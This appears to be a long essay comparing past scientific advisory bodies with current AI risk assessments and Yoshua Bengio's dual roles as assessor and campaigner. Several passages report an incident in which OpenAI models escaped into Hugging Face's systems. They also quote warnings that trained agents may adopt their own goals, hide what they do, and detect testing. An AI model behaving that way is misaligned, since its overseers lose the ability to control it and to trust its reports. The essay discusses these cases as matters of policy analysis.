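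DuBridge and David both publicly supported the president on the SST but still lost influence. DuBridge had told the SST review privately that the plane had "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". When a congressman pressed him in public, he answered, "I am a soldier," and supported the president's decision. He left in September 1970. David kept Garwin's report secret and campaigned for the plane. He resigned in January 1973 because, according to a White House source, he felt "less than useful". Nixon abolished David's office within weeks.

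Private advice had worked much better under earlier presidents. PSAC helped persuade Eisenhower not to deploy a missile defence, and Kennedy's advisers quickly helped persuade him too, although he had campaigned for one. Kistiakowsky recalled that such disputes took place entirely in private. Keeping their advice private was a good strategy for scientists as long as the president wanted to hear it.

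It worked badly during the Vietnam War. In 1966 the Jason group, independent scientists who advise the Pentagon, reported in secret that bombing North Vietnam was ineffective and proposed a barrier of sensors and mines instead. Kistiakowsky agreed to help build the barrier after Defense Secretary Robert McNamara promised to try to use it to stop the bombing. The bombing continued, and Kistiakowsky quietly resigned. One leader of the study gave up all his advisory posts and told Primack and von Hippel, "I was a dupe." Bridger writes that people on university campuses came to see the professors who advised the government as complicit in the war.

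Secrecy didn't protect Jason's reputation for neutrality inside the government either. Robert Ginsburgh, a National Security Council aide, complained that the scientists had judged the bombing far more rigorously than their own barrier. He had a point, since Bridger notes that the scientists calculated the barrier's success rate without allowing for the enemy's countermeasures, which they discussed separately.

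Officials could also use the authority of advisers who said nothing. When McNamara announced a light missile defence in 1967, he named seven scientists who opposed a heavier one. According to *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the source of Primack and von Hippel's chapters, he failed to mention that six of the seven opposed the light one too.

Primack and von Hippel argue that advisers tend to overestimate the influence they will have later if they keep quiet now. They also knew of no adviser who had sought publicity for an unfounded concern, though this may be because advisers who expect to be wrong stay silent. Nine years after their book came out, Sagan publicised nuclear winter, a danger whose size scientists still dispute.

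### Sagan's magazine article

Sagan was a Cornell astronomer and the presenter of *Cosmos*, then the most-watched series on American public television. He had also written part of President Carter's farewell address, including a passage on nuclear weapons, according to Lethal Heating's *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017). So he had taken a side on the arms race before he announced any findings about it.

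Sagan and four colleagues had calculated the effects of a nuclear war that set cities on fire. Soot would rise above most of the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air, spread around the hemisphere and absorb sunlight, leaving the ground dark and cold. They estimated that after a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures inland could fall to between −15°C and −25°C. Their paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983, but Sagan had already described the findings on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. He warned that human extinction couldn't be ruled out, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*.

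The article was timed for a conference in Washington, whose organisers had hired a public relations agency that April. At the conference, Sagan told scientists and reporters that he wished his findings were "only a ghost story", according to Fellman in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, calls him "the leading prophet" of a media campaign.

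Sagan mixed findings and policy from the beginning. In *Nuclear Winter*, published in *Parade*, Sagan (1983) pointed out that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or more, and concluded that there were far more weapons than deterrence could plausibly need. He went further that winter in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe* (1983), published in *Foreign Affairs*, proposing that the superpowers cut their arsenals below the level at which a war could bring on nuclear winter, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. He also wrote there that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than others. His own proposal had trouble meeting that standard, because the threshold depended on how much soot would rise and how long it would stay up, which were among the least certain parts of the calculation.

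The first model was also crude, with no winds and no oceans to keep the land warm. In 1986 the climate modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, closer to a nuclear autumn, though still bad enough to threaten harvests. They too published in *Foreign Affairs*. Since 2007 several groups using modern climate models have again found severe cooling that lasts for years, while others doubt that so much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

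### Did the publicity discredit nuclear winter?

The estimate would have needed correcting even if Sagan had published it only in *Science*, but the publicity changed how people took the correction. Readers who had first heard of the idea through a campaign could see a normal revision as a campaigner backing down, and conservatives who already distrusted him had a reason to stop listening. Lethal Heating's essay links this quarrel to later attacks on climate science.

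Sagan damaged his credibility in 1991 with a separate prediction that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells might disrupt farming across South Asia, which it did not. The next year, members of the National Academy of Sciences voted not to elect him. Some thought his research was too thin, and his supporters suspected envy of his television fame, so it is hard to attribute the vote to nuclear winter.

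Sagan's defenders think the publicity was justified. NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* credits the article, which reached ten million Americans, with changing the debate over whether anyone could win a nuclear war. NTI works to reduce nuclear dangers, so it has reason to favor this account. Mikhail Gorbachev lent it some support in 2000, when he said that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had strongly motivated him to act. But he was looking back about fifteen years, and he also had economic reasons to want fewer weapons.

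The Pentagon's response is better evidence about trust, because its officials took Sagan's warning fairly seriously but ignored his advice. In a 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear war might seriously disturb the climate, but argued that this supported its existing policy, including research on missile defence. Publicity may therefore have lost Sagan some conservative readers and still helped him in Moscow.

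### The IPCC's emails, glaciers and chair

In November 2009 someone stole thousands of emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in England and put them online. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data and silencing opponents, and called the affair Climategate. Several investigations found nothing to support the charges of manipulation, according to Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*.

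Soon afterwards, newspapers reported that the IPCC's 2007 assessment had wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by WWF, an environmental campaign group, and the IPCC's elaborate review procedure had failed to catch the error.

Reporters then turned to Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair. In 2008 he had urged people to give up meat one day a week. In 2009 he said that as chair he couldn't take a position on cutting carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million, but that as a human being he fully supported the goal. Few newspaper readers would have distinguished his personal view from his view as chair. He also advised energy companies and sat on their boards, though he said he had given away everything they paid him.

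On 10 March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies, to review the IPCC. The review covered procedures, management and communications (IPCC, 2010), and did not re-examine the climate science. The reviewers published their report in August. Their recommendations included more openness and more attention to alternative views (PBS, *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat*, 2010). They also wanted authors to say more clearly when a claim was speculative.

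Two of the recommendations concerned advocacy more directly:

- The InterAcademy Council thought that two six-year terms were too long for a chair, and proposed limiting the chair and other leaders to one assessment. It also wanted a strict conflict-of-interest policy covering leaders, authors, review editors and the staff responsible for content.
- It wanted rules on who could speak for the IPCC and how, as Inside Climate News' *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel* reports. The Independent quotes its warning against "straying into advocacy", and notes that it did not criticise Pachauri personally.

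According to the United Nations, when reporters asked Pachauri whether he would step down, he said that was for governments to decide. He stayed until 2015 and left for unrelated reasons.

Governments took up the recommendations at four sessions from October 2010, and the IPCC lists final decisions on procedures, management, conflicts of interest and communications. The guidance that leaders should keep personal views on policy out of official appearances dates from this period. Under the conflict-of-interest policy, a financial or professional interest counts as a conflict if it could impair someone's objectivity. A strongly held opinion counts as bias, not a conflict, if its holder has nothing to gain from it, so a scientist who wants a carbon tax can still write a chapter. The IPCC is supposed to manage bias by choosing authors with a balance of views.

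### How far trust fell

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010 and found that belief in climate change, concern about it and trust in scientists had all fallen significantly. A working paper of the same title found that the loss of trust due to Climategate was mainly among conservatives and strong individualists. Americans still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

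Most people had barely followed the affair. In June 2010 about a third of Americans remembered hearing of Climategate, and 71% of those couldn't recall any details. Unemployment was rising and a fight over health care dominated the news. Americans were losing trust in other institutions too, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the emails caused.

In Britain, the share of people calling climate change an urgent problem fell from 37% in 2009 to 28% in 2010, according to YouGov (2013). In 2013 the British public still trusted senior climate academics more than most other groups to tell the truth about climate change. Legal Planet's *Attitudes Toward Climate Change and Environmental Science* (2012) reports that 78% of people in a December 2012 US poll believed temperatures were rising, but only about a third trusted scientists completely or a lot on the environment. Pollsters asked different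 questions in different years, so these figures can't show when a recovery happened. They suggest that belief in warming was strong again within about three years, while many Americans remained wary of the scientists.

Governments had commissioned the IPCC's reports, and they continued to support it. In comments that the IPCC (2010) published, Belgium said it wanted the panel to "continue delivering" authoritative assessments and thanked the reviewers for their help.

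### Punishment and distrust

| Case | Who turned against the scientists | Who still used their work | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSAC | Nixon and his staff | Congress, while the votes lasted | Its role had been shrinking for a decade |
| Nuclear winter | Conservative commentators and some scientists | Gorbachev, by his own account | The first estimate was probably too high |
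| IPCC | Mainly conservative and individualist members of the public | Governments | Stolen emails and a factual error |

One way to tell punishment from distrust is to ask whether the audience would have objected if the scientists had campaigned for the other side. Nixon wouldn't have, since his own science adviser campaigned for Nixon's side. PSAC lost its place for disagreeing with him, and requiring its members to sound neutral would have helped only if it had also kept their conclusions from Congress. Pachauri's critics did have a complaint about neutrality, because he led a body that promised not to recommend policies. The conflict-of-interest rules and the guidance on speaking were sensible responses, though they couldn't have prevented the theft of the emails or the glacier error.

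Sagan falls between the two. He held no office that required neutrality, and nobody could fire him. But he asked people to accept an uncertain finding and a disarmament policy together, so opponents of the policy had a reason to look for faults in the finding, and they found some.

Staying quiet also gave scientists at the IPCC limited protection. Thousands of researchers had worked on its 2007 assessment, and many had never spoken publicly about climate policy. When the emails and the glacier error became news, people who lost trust in climate scientists could not easily distinguish these researchers from Pachauri.

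## Are AI risk assessments advocacy in disguise?

Pachauri's critics could quote his interviews, but the people who write the two AI assessments promise to recommend nothing. Critics who suspect them of favoring a particular policy therefore have to look for signs of it in their wording, sources and choice of subjects. Several have done so, mostly with the UN Panel.

### What to check

Stealth issue advocacy is hard to identify because readers usually can't tell what a panel's members privately want, but they can ask four questions about what the members wrote:

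1. Have they left out policies that a reasonable government might choose?
2. Do they state findings more firmly than the evidence allows?
3. Do they leave out experts who disagree?
4. Have they chosen subjects that favour one policy, without explaining the choice?

A single fault is weak evidence of advocacy. People who write a report in six weeks will leave things out through haste, and two honest panels can differ in how alarmed they sound about the same evidence because they weigh the consequences of error differently (inductive risk). Advocacy becomes a better explanation when the faults all favour the same policy. If a panel exaggerates the danger of cyberattacks, ignores the sceptics and mentions no remedy except licensing, readers should be suspicious. A panel that exaggerates both the danger of cyberattacks and the benefits of AI for farmers is probably overexcited about AI rather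 than promoting a policy.

### Dissent and certainty

A week after the UN Panel published its preliminary report, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it at length in Tech Policy Press. They first objected that the report presented "a smoothed broad consensus", although the Panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. They quote its disclaimer as saying that "no member endorses every point", but the members wrote only that nobody "is expected to endorse" every point, so all 40 may do so. Either way, readers can't find out who objected to what. Ressa's remark that the report was the minimum everyone agreed on supports the criticism, since it suggests that the members settled some arguments by cutting the disputed passages.

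The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported disagreement about the economy. They cite forecasts that run from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. They wrote that the risk of loss of control "grows significantly" as systems gain more agency, but did not mention LeCun or anyone else who doubts it. The charge of advocacy is therefore about half right, because they left out disagreement about the risk that one co-chair is best known for warning about.

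The Panel's members did better in September, in their first thematic brief, which dealt with OpenAI's escaped models. The models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The members wrote that some experts considered human extinction plausible, that others dismissed it as "highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate existed. In a second critique, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, three of the Umeå group, quote this passage and complain that it serves to justify concern about the models. That seems unfair, since in July they had asked the Panel to make disagreement visible. But they had also asked for the reasons behind each view, which the passage doesn't give.

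The United Nations press release for the brief was less careful. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that the Panel "does not predict severe loss of control" and that the immediate lesson of the incident was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". A few lines later, it says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". But if OpenAI skipped basic precautions, the incident can't show that those precautions no longer work. The release also warns that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. That would justify the weaker claim that safeguards may fail against more capable agents.

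*UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story reprinted by Global Issues, made the wording stronger again by reporting that the Panel had "called" for safeguards to be adapted. In the press release, it was one member, the AI engineering expert Qinghua Lu, who said "We need to adapt existing safeguards." A minister who saw only the headline would have thought the Panel was making a demand, when it had published an assessment.

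### Whose evidence

The Umeå group's second charge is that the Panel warns against developers' evidence but also relies on it. Its members write that safety tests are "designed largely by the companies being evaluated" and that the public's assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". A page earlier, they illustrate AI's progress with benchmark scores, including a rise from 8% to 45% in 16 months on a test called Humanity's Last Exam. That figure comes from Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers. The critics also object to the doubling time for software tasks, which METR measured. METR isn't a developer, though it needs developers' cooperation.

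The Panel does list reasons to distrust such scores. Models may have memorised the answers, and some can detect when they are being tested. But the Panel prints the scores without reducing them or saying how much readers should, so this charge is mostly correct.

A security blogger found a better example in the Panel's two-page box on the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model made by Anthropic. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* points out that the claims about Mythos come from Anthropic's own pages and from a post by Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's project to find software flaws. The Panel's reference list confirms this. The blogger calls the sources a "closed circle" whose record stops on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the project. That goes slightly too far, because Mozilla's post dates from May and reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws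 in its Firefox browser in April 2026, against a usual 20 to 30 a month. Mozilla is a fairly good source for that number because it had to fix the flaws itself. The Panel's only source for Mythos's discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, is Anthropic.

The Panel left out the words "Anthropic reports that", which readers needed even though Anthropic may well be telling the truth. The omission slightly overstates how certain the claim is, and it makes Anthropic look good more than it supports any policy.

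### Which risks come first

According to the Umeå group, the Panel puts advanced AI and catastrophic risk in the foreground and gives existing harms and inequalities "much thinner treatment". The Panel does emphasize advanced AI, and its members say that general-purpose systems are their main topic. But it doesn't give catastrophic risk the same prominence. Of the eight main findings, three deal with the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries and the gap between rich and poor countries, while others deal with disinformation and human rights. Only the finding on AI agents begins with loss of control. The summary of risks starts with child abuse images, deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots, and discusses possible catastrophes only after the words "Looking ahead".

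The complaint about unexplained priorities is stronger. The members write that they focus on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but they don't explain how they chose them. In July they gave examples of subjects for future briefs: the environment, child safety, whether governance instruments work, and uses of AI in fields such as space, courts and finance. They then devoted the first brief to loss of control. Tucker and colleagues ask why this incident came first and why the Panel treated it as a problem of AI agents, when ordinary failures of security and oversight could explain it. Bengio gave a partial answer in the press release, saying that researchers had long warned of three conditions (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) and that all three had now met "in a real system, not a laboratory". A new and serious incident is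 a good reason to change the order, but a published method for choosing subjects would still have helped. Without one, readers can't tell whether the choice reflects considered judgement or the interests of the most prominent members.

Critics often complain that AI safety research exaggerates risk and neglects harms that are already happening, and the Safety Report invites both complaints. The wording of its summary gives little support to the first. Bengio and colleagues leave open how fast AI will progress, and say that leading systems still struggle to count the objects in an image. They call AI scams and blackmail well documented but add that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". On biological weapons, they report that several companies added safeguards because tests "could not rule out" that a model would help novices. That sentence is accurate, though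 a hurried reader may take it to mean that the model *would* help them.

The page counts don't suggest an obsession with catastrophe either. Of about 51 pages on risks, loss of control gets eight, more than any other subject, and biological and chemical risks get seven. Scams, manipulation, unreliable output, jobs and human autonomy together take up 29. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, two well-known sceptics about catastrophic AI risk, also contributed, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. Their involvement means the writers had sceptics to consult, though it doesn't show that either sceptic agreed with the result.

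The complaint about neglect is correct. The subjects that the writers dropped in 2026 also included privacy and environmental damage. But they announced this in a footnote and argued that rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, so the omission was hardly stealthy. It did leave a gap, because they were relying on the UN Panel to cover the rest, and the panel hadn't yet held its first meeting.

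### Who made the machine

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds bias in the Panel's definition of AI. He compares it with earlier definitions from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and from the European Union.

| Definition | Where the objectives come from | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
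| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Systems "vary" in it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| UN Panel, 2026 | No mention | Systems have "varying degrees" of it |

The Panel describes AI systems as things that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning who builds them. Salvaggio thinks this omission affects how the Panel's members describe harm. For example, they write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", when companies trained the chatbots on human ratings and then released them. He also denies that neutrality required this wording. The IPCC repeatedly states that humans are warming the planet, which is a finding about causes rather than a recommendation.

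Salvaggio is right about the definition, and largely right that the members tend to write as if AI had no makers. But elsewhere they write that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", that many decisions about safeguards and releases "sit inside private firms", and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. Salvaggio himself praises a line in which they trace harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". Someone trying to protect AI companies from blame would have cut these statements, so careless writing explains the definition better than a hidden policy does.

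Tucker and colleagues make a similar charge about the September brief. In it, the members explained that words such as "cheat" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour, which followed from "deliberate corporate choices". Then they wrote that some agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit the group. The critics are right that this was a lapse, but they also call it "well-known" that such systems "categorically" lack intentions, a question philosophers have not settled.

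Tucker and colleagues' larger complaint is that the Panel concentrated on technical fixes and neglected legal liability, which they consider sufficient grounds for action against corporate misbehaviour. The Panel's members did discuss liability, calling it an established way to make those responsible pay for unsafe activity and listing difficulties such as proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm. An honest broker would present an option in roughly this way. Tucker and colleagues may be right that liability deserved more space, but they are asking the Panel to favour the policy they prefer.

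### Do opposite complaints cancel out?

Other readers think the Panel is too keen on AI. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the members criticise the power of a few firms while promoting a rapid spread of AI that would depend on the same firms. A country may build its own data centres and still need Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's models. He complains that the Panel "fails to recommend" reforms that would redistribute control. Its mandate forbids it to recommend them, but it could have described them. Its suggestions for narrowing the gap between countries include local investment, training, open models and a global fund. None of these would take computing power away from the firms that own it, so on the first of the four questions, McNeil has found a missing option.

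An organisation accused of being both too alarmed and too enthusiastic is not necessarily balanced. The accusations would suggest balance only if both sides were disputing the same claim, and even then weakly. The Panel's critics mostly object to different passages, so they can all be right. A single fault can also produce opposite complaints. If a panel overstates what AI can do, it makes AI look both more dangerous and more worth buying, which is why Salvaggio calls warnings of existential risk "free advertising" for the industry. In a report of fixed length, exaggerating one danger may also mean neglecting another, because it leaves fewer pages for the rest.

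The faults in the Panel's July report don't consistently favour one policy. Some sentences favour regulation and others favour adoption, while the box on Mythos favours Anthropic. The Umeå group also accuses the Panel's members of disparaging existing laws, such as the EU AI Act, and so encouraging governments to improvise. The group cites the US order of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The members do call current instruments "insufficient", but they also write that "Most instruments needed already exist", a contradiction they would presumably have noticed if they had a hidden agenda.

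The September brief comes closer to advocacy, at least in its publicity. The choice of incident, the language about unravelling and the suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security" support the case for urgent international action on AI agents, and the Panel released the brief as world leaders gathered in New York. But the members also published the more mundane explanation that OpenAI had neglected basic security, which an advocate would have been tempted to leave out.

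All the critics named so far wrote for the same website, Tech Policy Press, so their four articles are less independent than they look. Most of these critics worry more about corporate power than about AI escaping human control. The objection from Washington and from investors is almost the opposite.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In a June 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared sincere AI safety campaigners to the Baptists who supported Prohibition, and some AI executives to the bootleggers who profited from it. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the companies they were supposed to restrain. The argument is that frightening research encourages regulation, which helps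 large developers because they can afford licences and lawyers that start-ups can't.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported a California safety law that exempts developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. This is a fairly good answer to the point about start-ups, but Anthropic could still gain, since a law that makes its existing practices compulsory would cost less careful rivals more. Andreessen and Sacks also have interests, as investors in technology companies that might have to obey the rules. We can't infer much from either side's motives about whether the danger is real, just as bootleggers' profits from Prohibition didn't make alcohol any less harmful to the liver.

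Sacks was attacking a company, but an official who agreed with him would probably distrust any assessment that used the company's research. The two assessments give the charge little support. Neither proposes licensing, and the UN Panel lists "possible regulatory capture" among the dangers of concentrated AI. The Panel also calls open-source models, the main competition to the big American developers, "a critical pillar" of modern technology, while warning that nobody can recall one after release. A lobbyist for those developers would have included only the warning. The uncredited claims about Mythos give the charge more support, and would be the easiest passage for Sacks to quote.

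### Funders and interests

The Panel names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth originally came from technology. It doesn't disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. The Umeå group points this out but stresses that it is not evidence of capture.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in Byline Times in September, went further. It reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The acknowledgement matters because the Panel describes itself as independent. But a tie to a company's funder is more distant than a job at a technology company, which four members have, and neither shows that anyone changed what the Panel wrote. OpenAI got little visible benefit, since the Panel's first brief was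 about OpenAI's worst known accident.

The United Nations says in general terms that the members' duty to disclose conflicts of interest helps keep their advice impartial. The editors who help them draft also answer to the Panel on content. But the preliminary report includes no disclosures from individual members, and the UN's account of the rules doesn't mention members stepping aside when they have a conflict.

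Other bodies handle experts' conflicts of interest in different ways. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. The Umeå group wants the UN Panel to publish all declarations and set up a committee with rules on recusal. Notes in the group's own article disclose that Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the Panel and that Tech Policy Press has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Such disclosure can be painless, since readers can weigh both facts and still find the arguments good.

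During the Panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative relayed a proposal to allow at most three experts with industry ties in any working group. Such a cap wouldn't stop an expert from writing about their own employer. Oweke notes that a plenary of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy at the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, whereas the UN Panel's members have to write their own. Until they publish one, a member who works for a technology company could help draft a passage about that company's models, and readers would have no way of knowing.

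## Can one scientist both chair an assessment and campaign?

The UN Panel hasn't published a conflict-of-interest policy for its members, and its co-chair Yoshua Bengio holds many other posts. He leads assessments that make no recommendations, and he also asks governments, in his own name, for binding limits on AI. He does both in public, so anyone can compare his writing as chair with his campaigning.

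### Chair, adviser and campaigner

| Date | Assessment and advice | Campaigns and his own organisation |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Advises Canada's federal government | |
| March and May 2023 | | Pause letter; extinction statement |
| November 2023 | Britain commissions him to chair what becomes the Safety Report | |
| 2025 | First full edition of the Safety Report; joins the advisory board of a British research fund | Founds LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI; red lines call; superintelligence statement |
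| February 2026 | Second edition of the Safety Report | |
| March 2026 | Becomes co-chair of the UN Panel | |
| September 2026 | The Panel's brief on OpenAI's escaped models | Asks the UN Security Council for licensing |
| October 2026 | | Containment letter |

Britain knew it was choosing a campaigner when it appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair the assessment, seven months after the release of an open letter he had signed. In *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, published by Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, he said that AI had accelerated unexpectedly and that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. By the time of his appointment, according to The Logic, he was also co-chairing a Canadian minister's advisory council on AI while urging lawmakers to pass the government's AI bill.

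Bengio's two positions as chair give him different amounts of power. At the Safety Report, he had authority over the scope and chose the writers and senior advisers, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026). Kahl, who writes a newsletter on governance, found that Bengio's last documented term there ended on 31 March 2026. At the UN Panel, Bengio is one of 40 members, who divided the drafting among seven working groups. He told the General Assembly in June that any member could attend any group's meetings and that each group's volunteer facilitator had no extra say (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). A chair's opinions could therefore affect the Safety Report more easily than the Panel's report.

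### From the Panel's report to the Security Council

In the summer of 2026, Bengio issued one warning about AI with 39 co-authors, a stronger one with a single co-author, and the strongest on his own.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its July report that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture".

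On the same day, Bengio and Ressa released their own joint message. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes them as writing that the race for competitive advantage was "leading the world into risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated", and that AI "is becoming a weapon and a tool of domination". Knowing that people grossly underestimate a risk requires a reasonable estimate of it. The Panel's members later wrote that no reliable estimate existed for human extinction, so on the worst risk at least, the co-chairs' claim was a judgement rather than a finding, though it may be right.

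The United Nations (2026) called this "a personal message". But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists it alongside the press release on the report's official page, where a hurried official could easily mistake it for a foreword.

Twelve weeks later, on 23 September, Bengio addressed the Security Council. He called the dangers "real and imminent", while acknowledging that the future was "uncertain and debated". According to the text published by Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he asked for:

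- licences for the most advanced AI, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy
- compulsory liability insurance
- developers to convince independent experts of a system's safety, both before training it and before releasing it
- reports of all security incidents, using a common definition of an incident
- international agreements to back technical solutions that make AI "safe by design"

Requiring proof of safety before training could be the most drastic of these, but Bengio didn't specify what standard of proof he meant. In July he had told reporters that there were "still no known technical guarantees" that AI would follow instructions. If regulators insisted on a guarantee, nobody could train a leading model until someone invented one, which would come close to the ban in the superintelligence statement. If they only required independent testers to find no serious fault in earlier models,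 training could continue.

Bengio's speech built partly on the Panel's work. At the July launch, Ressa mentioned the report's "pharmaceutical, aeronautic analogy" while discussing independent assessment, and Bengio used much the same comparison to ask for licences. The Panel also listed difficulties with liability, such as very large losses, that would affect compulsory insurance. Bengio left these out, as one would expect in a short speech by an advocate.

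### In what capacity did he speak?

In the published text of his statement to the Council, he mentions neither the Panel nor LawZero, and he doesn't say that the views are his own. The day before the meeting, The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) announced him as the Panel's "vice-chair", the right body but the wrong title, citing an official from France, which had convened the meeting. When he was due to brief the Council in September 2025, before the Panel had any members, Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed him as a professor and co-president of LawZero.

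He was most likely speaking for himself, since he published the speech on his own website and co-chairing the Panel gives him no authority to demand laws on its behalf. But the audience had to work that out. Ressa had avoided this problem in July, when a reporter asked what the Panel would do if governments ignored it. She said, "This is me speaking not as a panel chair," before suggesting that journalists take the facts to the public, according to the United Nations transcript. At the same briefing, Bengio said that he and Ressa were among many scientists active in policy discussions "outside of the UN", but the Security Council is part of the UN.

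### Why let him do both?

Bengio's reputation helps the assessments reach busy people. The Panel's website calls him "the world's most cited computer scientist". When the second Safety Report came out in February 2026, a member of the House of Lords introduced it to the chamber by mentioning its 100 experts and its chair, according to Westminster Brief.

Bengio's opinions are also on record, so he can't easily be a stealth advocate. An official who considers him alarmist knows to read the passages on loss of control more carefully. Another chair might hold the same opinions without having signed anything, and readers would have no warning. Both assessments have many authors besides Bengio, and both carry disclaimers about whose views they represent.

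If Bengio stayed silent, his knowledge would also go to waste. At the July launch, an AFP reporter said that the IPCC had spent years explaining the science and "it didn't work", after which many of its experts joined the fight against climate change. Bengio answered that scientists have to get involved because "their voice matters". When he briefed the Security Council, the other three speakers ran OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Without him, the Council would have heard only from company heads, unless France had found another scientist.

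That is a good reason to let Bengio speak, but a weaker reason to let him speak while he co-chairs the Panel. The Council listed him as a speaker in 2025, when he was not co-chair, so he would probably still get invitations if he gave up the post.

### Have audiences confused him with the Panel?

Bengio made one of the better arguments against combining the roles when he warned in July that policy recommendations would politicise the Panel's work. If an audience doesn't distinguish the Panel from its co-chair, his own recommendations could also politicise its work.

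Journalists connected Yoshua Bengio's advocacy with his UN role. *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) identified him as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel directly below the headline. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) called him both a leading AI scientist and the Panel's co-chair, while its Chinese-language report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), used only his Panel title. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) instead introduced him as a Turing Award winner.

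This shows that people mention the Panel when they discuss Bengio, but not that they think the Panel supports licensing. Stanciuc presented licensing as Bengio's own demand. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers remember that distinction a week later.

Diplomats may be especially likely to forget it, because many already expect the Panel to make recommendations. At the June briefing, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, asked what "concrete recommendation" the Panel was considering on access to technology. Delegates from Brazil and Kenya also referred to the Panel's recommendations, which its mandate rules out. The European Union's delegate asked how the Panel would tell governments that its findings called for a response "without overstepping its mandate".

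### Have opponents used him against the reports?

There is less evidence of this. At the Security Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause. He also said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Both disagreed with the kind of measure Bengio had proposed, but in these accounts neither attacked him or the Panel. Nine days earlier, President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", a criticism that applied to many people besides Bengio.

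The order of events also makes it hard to blame Bengio for American hostility. The United States opposed the Panel's appointment in February 2026, a month before he became co-chair. It had nominated experts for the first Safety Report, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, even though Bengio was chair and had already signed the pause letter. The United States was missing from the second edition. Bengio had signed on to two more campaigns by then, but the country had also changed presidents, which seems the simpler explanation. China nominated experts for both editions.

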